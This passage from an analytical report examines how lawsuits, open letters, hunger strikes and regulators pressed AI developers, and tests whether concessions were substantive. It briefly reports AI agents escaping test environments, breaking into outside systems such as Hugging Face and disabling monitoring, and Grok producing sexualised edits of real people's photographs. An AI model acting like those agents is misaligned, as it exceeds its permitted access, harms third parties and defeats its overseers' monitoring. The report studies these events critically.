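Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. According to the complaint, which Johnson (2026) quotes at length in *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*, OpenAI answered his subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages to outsiders. The complaint is one side's account. The state used its legal power to get a number that neither journalists nor evaluators had obtained, but it says it did not get the details behind it.

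#### The state's two legal theories

The first claim is under California's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested its models under strict control and constant oversight, while removing safeguards during experiments and breaking its own internal policies. He also argues that letting agents enter other people's systems without permission was unlawful. To prove that OpenAI misled the public, the state has to show that the company's statements were misleading when it made them. OpenAI's published promises and internal records should provide most of the evidence, and the state wouldn't need to prove that the statements harmed a particular person.

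Bonta's second claim is that OpenAI is a public nuisance, which under California law is something harmful that affects a community or a considerable number of people. Lawyers have traditionally brought such claims over hazards such as polluted water. He argues that the possible harm to businesses, public institutions and internet users outweighs any social value of unsafe testing.

This claim looks harder to prove, because the damage so far has been small. Amodei, who thinks a more capable swarm could have caused a catastrophe, accepts that nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face attack and that the economic damage was minimal. California therefore has to rely partly on the risk of future harm. The figure of 80 supports that argument, because dozens of escapes suggest a continuing hazard rather than a single accident. If the court agrees, it could order OpenAI to change how it tests models before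 anything worse happens. Few of the outsiders who have pressed developers could obtain a comparable order.

The state also wants OpenAI to return money it gained through unfair practices, give up profits from them and pay up to $2,500 per violation for each defendant. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each defendant, the penalty would be at most $400,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. If the court instead counted every user whom OpenAI misled, a million violations by one defendant could bring a penalty of $2.5 billion. Even so, an order governing the company's experiments would probably affect it more than a fine.

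#### OpenAI's answer

Pusateri said that the lawsuit appeared to single out OpenAI over a problem that every major AI developer had identified. He pointed to the company's technical and independent reports and its stronger safeguards, and promised to keep working with Bonta's office. Anthropic and Meta have both said that their systems also broke into places they shouldn't have. Their disclosures support OpenAI's point about its competitors and weaken the state's claim that OpenAI's internal culture caused the problem, but they don't address the charge that OpenAI misled people about its precautions.

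OpenAI's best argument may be that it disclosed many of the facts now used against it. California relies on the company's own reports for several allegations, including that agents disabled monitoring. Other developers may conclude that it is safer to publish less. But California also blames OpenAI for withholding information, and a developer that says nothing risks having a victim disclose the incident first, as Hugging Face did. No court has yet ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law or created a public nuisance.

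## Campaigns that did not change developers' conduct

Most of the episodes described so far ended with a developer giving something up, and nearly all of them involved heavy press coverage. These successes alone can't show that coverage makes pressure work, because the campaigns that failed may have had just as much.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 campaigns succeeded and that 16 of those 20 got heavy coverage. If 64 of the 80 failures also got heavy coverage, the success rate was one in five both with it (16 of 80) and without it (4 of 20). If only 8 of the failures got it, heavily covered campaigns succeeded two times in three (16 of 24) and the rest about one time in twenty (4 of 76). The 20 successes are the same in both cases, so looking only at them can't show whether coverage made a difference.

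The political scientist Barbara Geddes showed in 1990 how badly this can mislead researchers. Some fast-growing economies, such as South Korea and Taiwan, had repressed their trade unions, and some scholars thought the repression helped growth. When Geddes added slower-growing countries, the relationship largely disappeared.

In the cases below, a campaign counts as a failure if its target did not meet the demand by the campaign's deadline. If the campaign set no deadline, the verdict is provisional. By this test, the 60 parliamentarians who wrote to Google failed, although Google then named some of its testers. EyesOnOpenAI, which wanted OpenAI to transfer its charitable assets to independent nonprofits, also failed. A campaign that fails this strict test may still have done some good.

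### The 2023 letter calling for a pause

The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI labs to immediately stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. The letter was dated 22 March, eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4. When Fortune (2023) covered it a week later, more than 1,100 people had signed, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak. The total eventually reached 31,810.

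The Future of Life Institute wanted every lab to pause for six months, until late September 2023. Its *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) gives the limit as models "larger than GPT-4", which isn't quite the same as more powerful, since a developer can sometimes get better results from a smaller model. The organisers also explained there that they didn't want to stop all AI research or withdraw products already on the market.

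OpenAI may have done roughly what the letter asked. Sam Altman said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and wouldn't for some time, and he told the Senate in May that it had no plans to start within six months. He also complained that the letter lacked technical detail, so there is little reason to think it changed his plans. Google was training Gemini at the time, and later claimed that the largest version beat GPT-4 on most benchmarks. Musk announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months after the letter. The labs did not pause, and The Decoder's *The AI Pause group is back with another warning about superintelligence* concluded that the letter had no impact on the industry's pace.

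The letter also divided people who might have joined in pressuring the companies. Timnit Gebru, who had co-written the audit of facial-analysis software, and the researchers Emily Bender and Margaret Mitchell objected that it focused on hypothetical threats and ignored present misuse, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race*.

Amodei still thinks that a pause in 2023 "made little sense" because the models of that time couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers would have learned little from studying them for six months. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. This is a serious objection, though his own company would have had to stop. The extra time could also have gone to legislation, which doesn't require a dangerous model to study.

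### The hunger strikes and the superintelligence statement

In September 2025 Guido Reichstadter, an American activist, began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's office in San Francisco to demand that the company stop developing more powerful AI. A few days later Michaël Trazzi and Denys Sheremet began one outside Google DeepMind's office in London with a narrower demand. They wanted Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, to say publicly that the company would stop building frontier models if the other major developers agreed to stop too. Trazzi ended his strike after about a week for health reasons, Sheremet after a little over two weeks, and Reichstadter after about a month. Neither company met the strikers' demands.

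The statement that Trazzi and Sheremet asked for would have committed Google to very little, because a promise that depends on every competitor may never take effect. In Baron and Diermeier's model, a company grants such a minor request if it expects any noticeable harm from refusing. Google presumably expected almost no harm from two people fasting in public.

In January 2026 Hassabis told an interviewer in Davos that he thought he would support a pause if every company and country took part, which is close to what the London strikers had demanded. The strike is a weak explanation for his answer, because he gave it four months later, in reply to a question, and had long favoured international cooperation on AI.

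The Future of Life Institute organised another appeal, the Statement on Superintelligence, on 22 October 2025. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence (AI vastly more capable than humans) until there was "broad scientific consensus" that this could be done safely, and strong public support. More than 1,000 people had signed when The Decoder reported on it. They ranged from Susan Rice, a former US national security adviser, to Steve Bannon. Bloomberg Law's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) also lists Bannon as a signatory.

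It is harder to tell whether a developer has refused this demand than whether one ignored the 2023 letter, because the statement set no deadline and didn't name the companies or governments that should act. The signatories also didn't fully agree on what they were asking for. Stuart Russell told reporters that it was not a ban or a moratorium "in the usual sense" but a proposal to require adequate safety measures. Such wording makes a statement easier to sign but gives developers few specific requests to accept or refuse.

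On the evidence so far, the statement has failed. A year after its release, no government had adopted the prohibition, and developers were working toward what it would have banned. Amodei wrote in September 2026 that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build its own successors.

### Two withdrawn promises

Google's promise not to build AI for weapons was a concession to its employees, thousands of whom protested in 2018 against Project Maven, under which Google helped the Pentagon analyse drone footage. Google decided not to renew the contract and published principles listing uses of AI it would not pursue, including weapons and any surveillance that violated international norms.

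On 4 February 2025 Google removed the list. Hassabis and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, said that countries were competing for leadership in AI, that democracies should lead, and that companies and governments with democratic values should work together on AI that supports national security. Human rights groups and some employees objected, but Google didn't restore the promise, which had lasted less than seven years. That summer it took one of the Pentagon's contracts for prototype military AI tools. A study of employee pressure that covered events only up to 2019 would have counted the promise among the clearest successes.

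In its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped this commitment. Anthropic argued that if one careful developer stopped while others continued, the least careful would set the pace and the world might end up less safe. Under the new policy, it would not pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors.

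Defense Secretary Hegseth gave Amodei his ultimatum on military use the same day, but this is probably a coincidence. The policy covers when a model is too dangerous to train or release, not how the armed forces may use it, and a company can't rewrite such a document in a few hours.

Criticism has not brought the old commitment back. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely. But he doesn't say what finding would convince the company of this, so outsiders can't tell whether it is doing what he said it would.

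Google and Anthropic both gave competition as their reason, and critics had no good answer because they couldn't make anyone else stop. If that reason was sincere, even a more popular campaign against one company might have failed.

### An employees' letter that the companies endorsed

*Pacing the Frontier* (2026), a statement by employees of AI companies, said that AI might soon automate AI research, that progress might then outrun people's ability to control it, and that no company or country could easily slow down alone. It asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately setting the pace of AI progress.

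The signatories published the statement on 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The website listed 1,171 names at one point, and thezvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* counted 1,224 a day after the statement came out. The signatories included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief AI scientist Shengjia Zhao.

OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement. OpenAI said that the world would need to pace AI "at some point in the future", according to The Business Times' *Tech employees call for US-backed global effort to manage risks*. Google said only that it was committed to developing AI safely, according to Metz and Ghaffary's *More than 1,100 workers of AI firms calls on US govt*.

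The letter is hard to classify because the signatories made their request to the government, so a developer could endorse it without changing anything. Thezvi stressed that they wanted mechanisms for later use, not a slower pace now. The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reported that some signatories wanted less than others. Danny Sawyer of Google thought that deliberate pacing might do more harm than good, but he preferred having a plan to panicking. The letter also barely fits the definition of outside pressure, because several signatories run the companies concerned.

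Anthropic's endorsement can't have been a change of mind, since Metz and Ghaffary note that in June the company had already favoured a system through which governments and developers could decide together to slow down. The letter may still have made it easier to act on that view. John Schulman, a signatory and the chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, thought the letter was valuable because it established "common knowledge" that developers might need to coordinate. An executive who wanted to slow down might have worried before July that competitors would treat this as weakness, but could afterwards point to hundreds of their own staff.

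Amodei's September essay provides some support for this explanation. He gave his proposal the letter's title and linked to the letter's website, but he did not include the letter among his reasons for changing his view. The signatories had not asked for his first step, admitting outside evaluators. When Anthropic gave METR employee-level access in October, UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* traced the decision to the essay, not to the letter.

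Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic took a further step on 30 November. It postponed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve security and alignment (how well the model's behaviour fits its developers' intentions). Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), a repost on a site hostile to the plan, adds that Anthropic paused general releases of new frontier models until it could better detect misuse, and that Amodei said no particular incident had caused the delay.

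Anthropic will also wait 14 days after training a record-setting model before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei wants Congress to require 60 to 90 days. Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, found the 14-day wait so short that it nearly left him speechless. He assumes, generously in his view, that once AI can improve itself, it would need six more generations of models to reach a critical level. Six 14-day waits would add 84 days.

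The delay is a real change in conduct, and probably a significant competitive disadvantage, since Amodei says that the leading American developers are seldom more than a few months apart. It is much less clear how much the July letter contributed. Anthropic's leaders had signed it, had held similar views in June and had seen a competitor's agents attack another company. The letter's clearest effects are that it drew two public endorsements and supplied a vocabulary. There is even less reason to connect the letter with OpenAI's pauses in training, which followed incidents involving OpenAI's own agents.

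The signatories have also made little progress with the government. In September, President Trump rejected a slowdown, according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. That month the White House agreed to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could help after an accident, but it wouldn't control the pace of research, and no public evidence connects it with the letter. The letter set no deadline, so its demand remains open.

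### The nonprofits' lawsuit

Four nonprofit groups are now seeking in court what the 2023 signatories couldn't get by persuasion. On 12 November 2026 the Alliance for Secure AI, Public Citizen, the Heat Initiative and the Irreplaceable Education Fund sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers can't control their own tech*. They want the court to stop the five companies from building or deploying anything more capable than their current best models, and to forbid AI systems from directing AI research on their own, Nagle explains in *Just the Docs*.

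The nonprofit groups make a single claim, under California's Unfair Competition Law, and argue that the companies are creating a public nuisance. Much of their evidence comes from the companies. It includes reports of agents that escaped from test environments and warnings from executives such as Amodei and Musk that AI might destroy civilisation, according to Hindustan Times' *Nonprofit groups sue OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX's AI division*.

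The groups may struggle to show that they have a right to sue. Since 2004, private parties have been able to sue under the law only if they have lost money or property because of the conduct they complain of. 24 Chasa's *Организации съдят пет AI гиганта с искане да спрат развитието на технологията*, which relays a report by Politico, says the case will test, among other questions, whether groups with no direct injury can sue. The groups argue that the hacks force companies and individuals to spend more to protect their networks, possibly to address this requirement. California's attorney general, who sued OpenAI under the same law four days later, doesn't face this problem.

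A judge may also hesitate to halt an entire industry over harm that has mostly not happened yet. In September, Florida made a narrower request, asking a court to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Hindustan Times reported in November that the motion was still pending. No ruling in the nonprofits' case had been reported by the end of November, so it can't yet be counted as a success or a failure.

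### Whether failed campaigns work slowly

Judging a campaign by its own deadline may be too harsh. Campaigners can change public opinion, prepare legislators to act, or make a moderate proposal look reasonable beside an extreme one, and any of these may take years.

The best evidence in AI concerns legislation. In April 2023, a dozen members of the European Parliament who were working on the AI Act published an open letter responding to the call for a pause. They shared some of its concerns, though not its more alarmist statements, and promised that the Act would include rules for very powerful AI. The Act adopted in 2024 contains such rules, which developers now have to follow. Legislators had already been debating how to cover general-purpose models, and ChatGPT's popularity would have kept that debate going without the pause letter. But the members cited the call for a pause in writing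 while they were drafting the law, which is better evidence of its influence than timing alone. The pause letter may therefore have modestly affected developers through a law that its signatories hadn't specifically requested.

Polls are less helpful. In April 2023 YouGov found that 69 per cent of Americans supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. But a single poll can't show that the letter persuaded anyone, because people might have given the same answer a month earlier. The Pew Research Center has asked Americans the same question repeatedly:

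| Year of Pew survey | More concerned than excited about AI in daily life (per cent) |
|---|---|
| 2021 | 37 |
| 2022 | 38 |
| 2023 | 52 |
| 2024 | 51 |
| 2025 | 50 |

Concern jumped between the surveys of December 2022 and summer 2023. The letter appeared in those months, but so did GPT-4, and hundreds of millions of people were hearing about ChatGPT for the first time. Concern then stayed level for two years while activists continued campaigning. If the campaigns were steadily winning people over, concern should have risen further. The campaigns might have kept it from falling, but these surveys can't show whether they did.

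The third possibility, that extreme demands help moderate ones, is what sociologists call a radical flank effect. Pressure from the Rainforest Action Network made Greenpeace a more attractive partner for Staples in this way. Something similar may have happened with "pacing". Thezvi credits the organisers of the July letter with distinguishing it from a pause, a slowdown or a shutdown, a distinction that would have meant much less if nobody had been calling for those. Anthropic's delay looks moderate beside the demand of 2023:

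| | Letter of March 2023 | Anthropic's delay of November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Who stops | All AI labs | Anthropic |
| What stops | Training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 | Main training of its next frontier model |
| For how long | At least six months | At least six weeks |
| Who can check | The pause was to be public and verifiable | Anthropic decides in January whether it has made enough progress |

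But the earlier campaigns may equally have made the organisers' work harder. According to The Indian Express, people who warned of extinction gradually came to be disparaged as "AI doomers", and the July organisers may have avoided the word "pause" because it had become a liability. In experiments published in 2022, the sociologists Brent Simpson and Robb Willer and the psychologist Matthew Feinberg found that a radical group increased support for a moderate one when it used radical tactics, but not when it only had a radical agenda. An open letter is a mild tactic, whatever it demands, so this finding gives AI campaigners limited encouragement.

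A claim that campaigns influenced developers slowly needs some result that would count against it, or no campaign could ever be judged a failure. Amodei wants Congress to legislate a speed limit on AI that improves itself. If Congress does so, the hearings and committee reports should show whether legislators were thinking of the letters or of the Hugging Face attack. The case for the campaigns' influence would be weaker if those records cited only the attack, or if countries with hardly any campaigning passed similar laws. And if developers return to their old pace once the incidents are out of the news, with no law to stop them, it will be hard to argue that the campaigns changed what developers regard as acceptable.

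## How to tell a substantive response from a cosmetic one

A campaign may win a concession that is only cosmetic, meaning that the company changes its statements or formal policy while its practice stays much the same. A response is substantive if it changes what the company does, in a way that outsiders can check and that lasts after attention fades. Sociologists were studying this difference decades before anyone pressed an AI developer to change, and their work suggests what to look for.

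### Policies that don't change practice

Meyer and Rowan (1977), in *Institutionalized Organizations*, argued that organisations adopt many of their departments and procedures because others expect respectable organisations to have them. These bring legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work. If they get in the way, the organisation keeps them on paper while its staff carry on as before, which sociologists call decoupling.

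In 1992, Lauren Edelman, who studied law and organisations, described how American employers responded after Congress banned discrimination at work. According to *Organizations and Law*, an episode of the podcast Talking About Organizations on her research, the law never clearly defined discrimination, so employers had to decide what it meant and measure their own compliance. The measures that spread were those that visibly showed effort, such as grievance procedures, but an employer could have one and still discriminate. California's SB 53 gives AI developers similar discretion, since each writes its own safety framework.

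A company can also carry out a policy faithfully and still not achieve the policy's aim. *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk* (Bromley and Powell, 2012) distinguishes this problem from the more familiar one of a policy that nobody carries out. Suppose a developer promises to test its models for help with making biological weapons. It might skip the tests, or it might run them all and learn little because the questions don't reflect what an attacker would need to know. Fixing one problem can worsen the other, since strict, uniform rules make compliance easier to see but may suit a particular company badly. The management scholar Frank Wijen described this trade-off in an article on environmental and social standards, and *Is Decoupling Becoming Decoupled from Institutional Theory?* (Haack and Schoeneborn, 2014) is a commentary on that article.

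A gap between policy and practice isn't always deliberate. *Faking it or muddling through?* (Crilly, Zollo and Hansen, 2012) drew on 359 interviews about 17 multinational companies and found that companies under identical pressure fell short of their policies for different reasons. Where nobody coordinated the response across the company, the gap was sometimes intentional and sometimes unplanned.

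The best evidence on when promises change practice comes from American industrial sites covered by the Clean Air Act. *Making Self-Regulation More than Merely Symbolic* (Short and Toffel, 2010) used data from 1993 to 2003 to study which sites kept a promise to police themselves. Sites were more likely to keep it when regulators closely watched them and their competitors, and when they had made it without an explicit threat of punishment. Sites with poor records were significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can be useful but can't replace enforcement. In *Virtue or Else*, Ruvinsky's summary of the work, Short says activists can help by providing "another set of eyeballs".

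In a companion study, *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up*, Toffel and Short looked at pollution itself. Abnormal releases of toxic pollution became less common at sites that had promised to police themselves, but the evidence was strong only for sites with clean records. The sites chose whether to promise, so some may have been improving already. The finding about threats also needs care when applied to AI, because OpenAI made seven changes in Italy under a very explicit threat. Threats may be good at getting a company to act quickly but worse than close observation at getting it to continue.

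### Six tests

The research suggests asking six things about a concession:

1. Does it meet the demand?
2. Does it bind the company?
3. Does it cost the company something?
4. Can outsiders check it?
5. Did it last?
6. Did the harm fall?

The last test matters most, because outsiders usually want a concession in order to reduce a harm. Passing the other five gives reasons to expect a reduction, which is useful mainly when nobody has measured one. Counting how many tests a response passes would therefore be a mistake, and each test can also give a misleading result.

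Meeting a demand is weak evidence of a substantive response if the demand was itself weak or misdirected. A company that grants half of an ambitious request may do more good than one that fully complies with a modest request. Even binding terms can be too vague to enforce, as with OpenAI's commitment to California on risks to teenagers.

The cost of a response shows how serious a company is, but not how much the response helps. Dropping the threat to former employees' equity cost OpenAI little, but it protected most of the savings of some of those people. A company can also spend a lot of money on a safeguard that doesn't work.

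Outsiders can most easily check things like publication dates, so a company may improve on those and neglect what is harder to see. How long a measure lasts is also an imperfect sign of substance, because a measure may disappear when a better one replaces it, or survive because it never inconvenienced anybody. Even a fall in harm can have other causes, such as users losing interest or moving to another product where nobody measures the harm.

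### Grok's altered photographs

People could use Grok, xAI's chatbot, on its own website and app, or by tagging its account on X, Elon Musk's social network, where it replied publicly. In late December 2025, X users began asking the account to edit photographs to undress people or put them in bikinis, and it complied. According to The Decoder, the requests surged after Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini on 31 December.

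The research group AI Forensics, in *Grok Generating Flood of Sexualized Images of Women and Minors* (2026), analysed more than 20,000 images that the Grok account made between 25 December and 1 January. It found that 53 per cent showed people in minimal clothing, and 81 per cent of those people appeared to be women. About 2 per cent of all the images seemed to show someone aged 18 or under.

The watchdog group CCDH examined 20,000 of some 4.6 million images and estimated that Grok had made about 3 million sexualised ones in 11 days, including 23,338 that were probably of children. The New York Times (2026) estimated that Grok had made at least 1.8 million sexualised images of women. CCDH's figure for children is based on 101 images in its sample, so sampling error alone means the true number could be between about 19,000 and 28,000. CCDH also relied partly on AI to classify the images. In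 *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, the legal scholar Suzanne Vergnolle (2026) presents this central estimate as a minimum when she writes "at least" 23,000.

Officials in several countries reacted within days. The table combines accounts from *UK regulator investigates X over Grok AI's role in generating sexualized deepfakes* (The Decoder), *Musk's xAI curbs sexually explicit image generation in Grok* (Kapoor, 2026), *Elon Musk’s Grok still produces sexualised images at times* (Reuters) and *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) by Ofcom, Britain's online safety regulator.

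| Date (2026) | What officials did | What X or xAI did |
|---|---|---|
| 5–9 January | Ofcom demanded answers by 9 January; the European Commission ordered X to keep its documents on Grok | Limited image-making through the Grok account to paying users |
| 12 January | Ofcom opened a formal investigation | |
| 14 January | | Said the account could no longer edit real people into revealing clothing, and promised further limits where such images are illegal |
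| 16 January | California's attorney general told X and xAI to stop generating nonconsensual explicit images | |
| 26 January | The European Commission opened an investigation | |
| By October | Ofcom continued to press xAI | Stopped people in the UK from making or viewing pornographic images on Grok's own service, and its companion chatbots from having sexually explicit conversations with them |

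Outside pressure almost certainly produced the January restrictions. xAI had offered a "spicy mode" since the previous summer, and it had begun adding restrictions by the day answers to Ofcom were due. But victims, journalists and several governments were all complaining at once, so the restrictions can't be credited to any one of them. It is easier to credit Ofcom with the later changes, because they apply to people with British internet addresses.

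#### Before and after

Two groups tested whether the restrictions worked. AI Forensics' *AI-Generated Image Abuse* (2026) repeated the measurement on X. Nine Reuters reporters in Britain and the United States gave the chatbot photographs of themselves and one another, all clothed, and often told it that the person in the picture had not consented.

| | Before the restrictions | Mid-January | 27–28 January |
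|---|---|---|---|
| Grok account on X: images showing people in minimal clothing | 53 per cent | Under 10 per cent | No figure |
| Grok chatbot: prompts that produced a sexualised image | No test | 45 of 55 (82 per cent) | 29 of 43 (67 per cent) |

The fall on X is large, but AI Forensics measured it on 13 and 14 January, so xAI must have made much of the change before announcing it on the 14th. The earlier limit to paying users may explain part of the fall, or xAI may have added safeguards without announcing them. Because the figures are shares and far fewer people could make images by then, the number of sexualised images probably fell even more.

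Reuters' results are harder to interpret. Without a round from December, they can't show whether the chatbot had improved. Reuters could not tell why the second rate was lower. Even if nothing had changed between the rounds, chance would produce a gap that big about one time in ten, assuming the prompts were independent and equally difficult. But ChatGPT, Gemini and Meta's Llama were given the same or nearly the same prompts and refused all of them, so xAI could have built a chatbot that refused them too.

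#### The six tests applied to Grok

The January restrictions only partly met the demand from officials and victims that the images stop. xAI mostly stopped them where everyone could see them. Ofcom says that, at the same time, xAI also blocked its separate service from making images of real people in revealing clothing. Yet Reuters' reporters, at least one of them in London, still got such images in their tests. Either xAI introduced the block after those tests or the block didn't work well.

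The restrictions were formally voluntary, though X already had legal duties to deal with illegal images. Ofcom can fine X up to 10 per cent of its worldwide revenue, but a gap in British law prevents Ofcom from investigating how Grok's separate service creates images. The EU's ban on AI tools that make nude images of people without their consent took effect in December 2026, giving European regulators a firmer basis to demand that xAI keep the safeguards.

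The first restriction may have cost xAI nothing. Paying users' share of the images rose from 22 per cent to virtually all, and AI Forensics objected that X was making money from the restriction. Fortune (2026) noted the counterargument that the company can more easily identify a paying user who breaks the law. Bloomberg's *XAI Limits Grok Images After Uproar Over Sexualized Content* (2026) reported that people could still make images for free in the Grok app. The change of 14 January probably cost more, because it withdrew a popular feature even from subscribers.

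Outsiders could check the results easily, but xAI gave them little help. It answered Reuters' detailed questions with "Legacy Media Lies". Vergnolle found that none of the three annual risk reports X had filed under EU law assessed Grok, and that one classed the spread of child abuse images as a low risk.

The improvement on X lasted at least until the end of January, when Reuters found that the flood of images had not returned. Months later, *WIRED* found that Grok was still hosting sexualised images of famous women, according to International Business Times UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge*. xAI removed the images the magazine had found. There is no later measurement comparable with AI Forensics' two.

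Harm fell sharply on X and by an unknown amount elsewhere. An image that a user makes in private embarrasses its subject less than one posted in a public reply, but the user can still post it. The restrictions also did not cover existing images. On 15 January, 29 per cent of the sexualised images of children in CCDH's sample were still accessible, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

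The response was therefore substantive on X and closer to cosmetic on Grok's own service, at least until later in the year. The difference may be due to confusion as much as to deliberate choice. Vergnolle cites a report that Grok's safety team had only two or three people for most of 2025. But by late January, xAI had been hearing about the problem for weeks.

### The main concessions compared

The table applies the same tests to other concessions. The standard for the first test is what the people who obtained each concession had asked for.

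| Concession | Met the demand | Binding | Costly | Checkable | Lasted | Harm fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI frees former staff to criticise it | Mostly | Unclear | No | Yes | Yes | Probably |
| OpenAI accepts California's terms on its structure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly | Yes, for a year | Unclear |
| OpenAI announces surveillance limits for the Pentagon | Partly | Unclear | Unclear | No | Unclear | Unclear |
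| OpenAI blocks Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. | Yes | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Probably |
| Character.AI ends open-ended chat for minors | Mostly | No | Somewhat | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| OpenAI adds parental controls and a teenage version | Partly | No | Somewhat | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Meta suspends teenagers' access to AI characters | Mostly | No | Somewhat | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
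| Google publishes a fuller report on Gemini 2.5 Pro | Partly | No | No | Yes | Unclear | Unclear |
| Anthropic admits METR | Mostly | Unclear | Yes | Partly | Too early | Too early |
| OpenAI admits four assessors | Partly | For the pilot | Somewhat | Partly | Too early | Too early |
| xAI restricts Grok's image editing | Partly | Partly | Somewhat | Yes | Partly | On X |

Several entries could reasonably be judged differently. For example, OpenAI's notices to former staff may not bind the company. The harm probably fell because people could speak without risking their equity, but nobody knows how many had stayed silent because of the old terms.

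California's terms score well because the attorneys general signed them. The campaigners who wanted to stop the restructuring would put "partly" in the first column. The last entry in that row is uncertain because outsiders don't know whether OpenAI's safety committee has ever used its power to halt a release. Outsiders also can't confirm that the limits announced for the Pentagon contract are in the signed text.

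Character.AI's ban may not survive the company's bankruptcy, and Meta called its suspension temporary. No one has measured what happened to the affected teenagers in either case. Some may be better off, while others may have lied about their age or moved to a service with fewer safeguards. OpenAI's changes for teenagers have lasted, but the published tests predate the teenage version.

A safety report reduces harm only if somebody acts on it, so Google's report could probably rate no better than "unclear". Anthropic's "mostly" rating is based on comparing METR's access with the terms METR had published, and Anthropic's removal of evidence from the first assessment counts against it. Anthropic gives something up by granting METR access, even if no money changes hands, because outsiders get to see secrets.

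### The value of an empty promise

Cosmetic responses may still matter, because outsiders can hold a company to its promises. Florida and California used OpenAI's public assurances against it in their lawsuits, and critics of the company's pilot could quote Altman's promise. SB 53 can give legal force to a safety framework that a developer wrote for show.

This is a good reason for outsiders to get promises in writing, but it doesn't make promises as good as results. Neither state has won its case yet, and a company can withdraw a promise that embarrasses it, as Google did with its pledge not to build AI for weapons. A vague promise is also hard for a court or a journalist to hold a company to.

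Promises can also reduce pressure too soon. Toffel and Short found that regulators paid less attention to industrial sites that had promised to police themselves. Similarly, Malaysia and the Philippines lifted their blocks on the chatbot Grok after X announced its January restrictions, but at the end of that month Reuters' reporters were still getting sexualised images from two-thirds of their prompts. A regulator that can block a product could wait for an independent test before lifting the block, since the company has most reason to fix the problem while it is losing users.

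## Conditions under which developers gave way

OpenAI gave way to a reporter within a week, while Anthropic refused an ultimatum from the Pentagon, which had far more power than any reporter. An outsider's strength alone therefore doesn't explain who succeeds. Six conditions might help to explain it:

- Outsiders had evidence that the company could not deny.
- The company needed a decision from an outsider, usually by a certain date.
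- The demand was specific enough for anyone to tell whether the company had met it.
- Conceding would cost the company little.
- The company faced a credible threat of legal action, or of losing staff or customers.
- The company had visibly broken an earlier promise.

### How to compare a few cases

One of these conditions wasn't necessary if any developer gave way without it, and wasn't sufficient if any developer held out when it was present. A condition that is neither can still matter, because it may work only in combination with others. The sociologist Charles Ragin developed Qualitative Comparative Analysis to find such combinations. Researchers record whether each condition was present in each case, then look for combinations that occur in successes but not in failures.

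*Qualitative Comparative Analysis, Necessary Conditions, and Limited Diversity* (Cooper and Glaesser, 2016) discusses an example that resembles the AI cases. Olav Schram Stokke compared ten attempts to shame those responsible for harmful fishing practices into changing them. Five worked, and in all five the critics could cite the official scientific advisers. But critics could also cite the advisers in three of the five failures, so expert backing wasn't sufficient.

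All three shaming attempts that asked for an easy change succeeded, but only two of the seven that asked for a harder one did. In both, the target needed new deals with the other parties and would suffer politically at home for refusing. Ragin concluded in *The Challenge of Small (and Medium) N Research* that critics needed expert backing for shaming to work, along with either an easy demand or both of these pressures on the target. Whether the target had broken an earlier commitment made no difference to this result.

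### Fifteen campaigns

The table records the six conditions for nine campaigns that got at least part of what they wanted and six that failed.

| Campaign (target) | Undeniable evidence | Needed a decision | Specific demand | Cheap to concede | Credible threat | Broken promise | Gave way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italy's conditions for ChatGPT (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
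| Exit agreements (OpenAI) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Mostly |
| Attorneys general's terms (OpenAI) | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes |
| Sora videos of Martin Luther King Jr. (OpenAI) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Unclear | No | Yes |
| The Raines' lawsuit (OpenAI) | Yes | No | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Partly |
| Backlash over the Pentagon contract (OpenAI) | Yes | No | No | Unclear | Yes | No | Partly |
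| Chatbots for minors (Character.AI) | Yes | No | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Mostly |
| Journalists and the Gemini report (Google) | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | Partly |
| Grok's altered photographs (xAI) | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Yes | Unclear | Partly |
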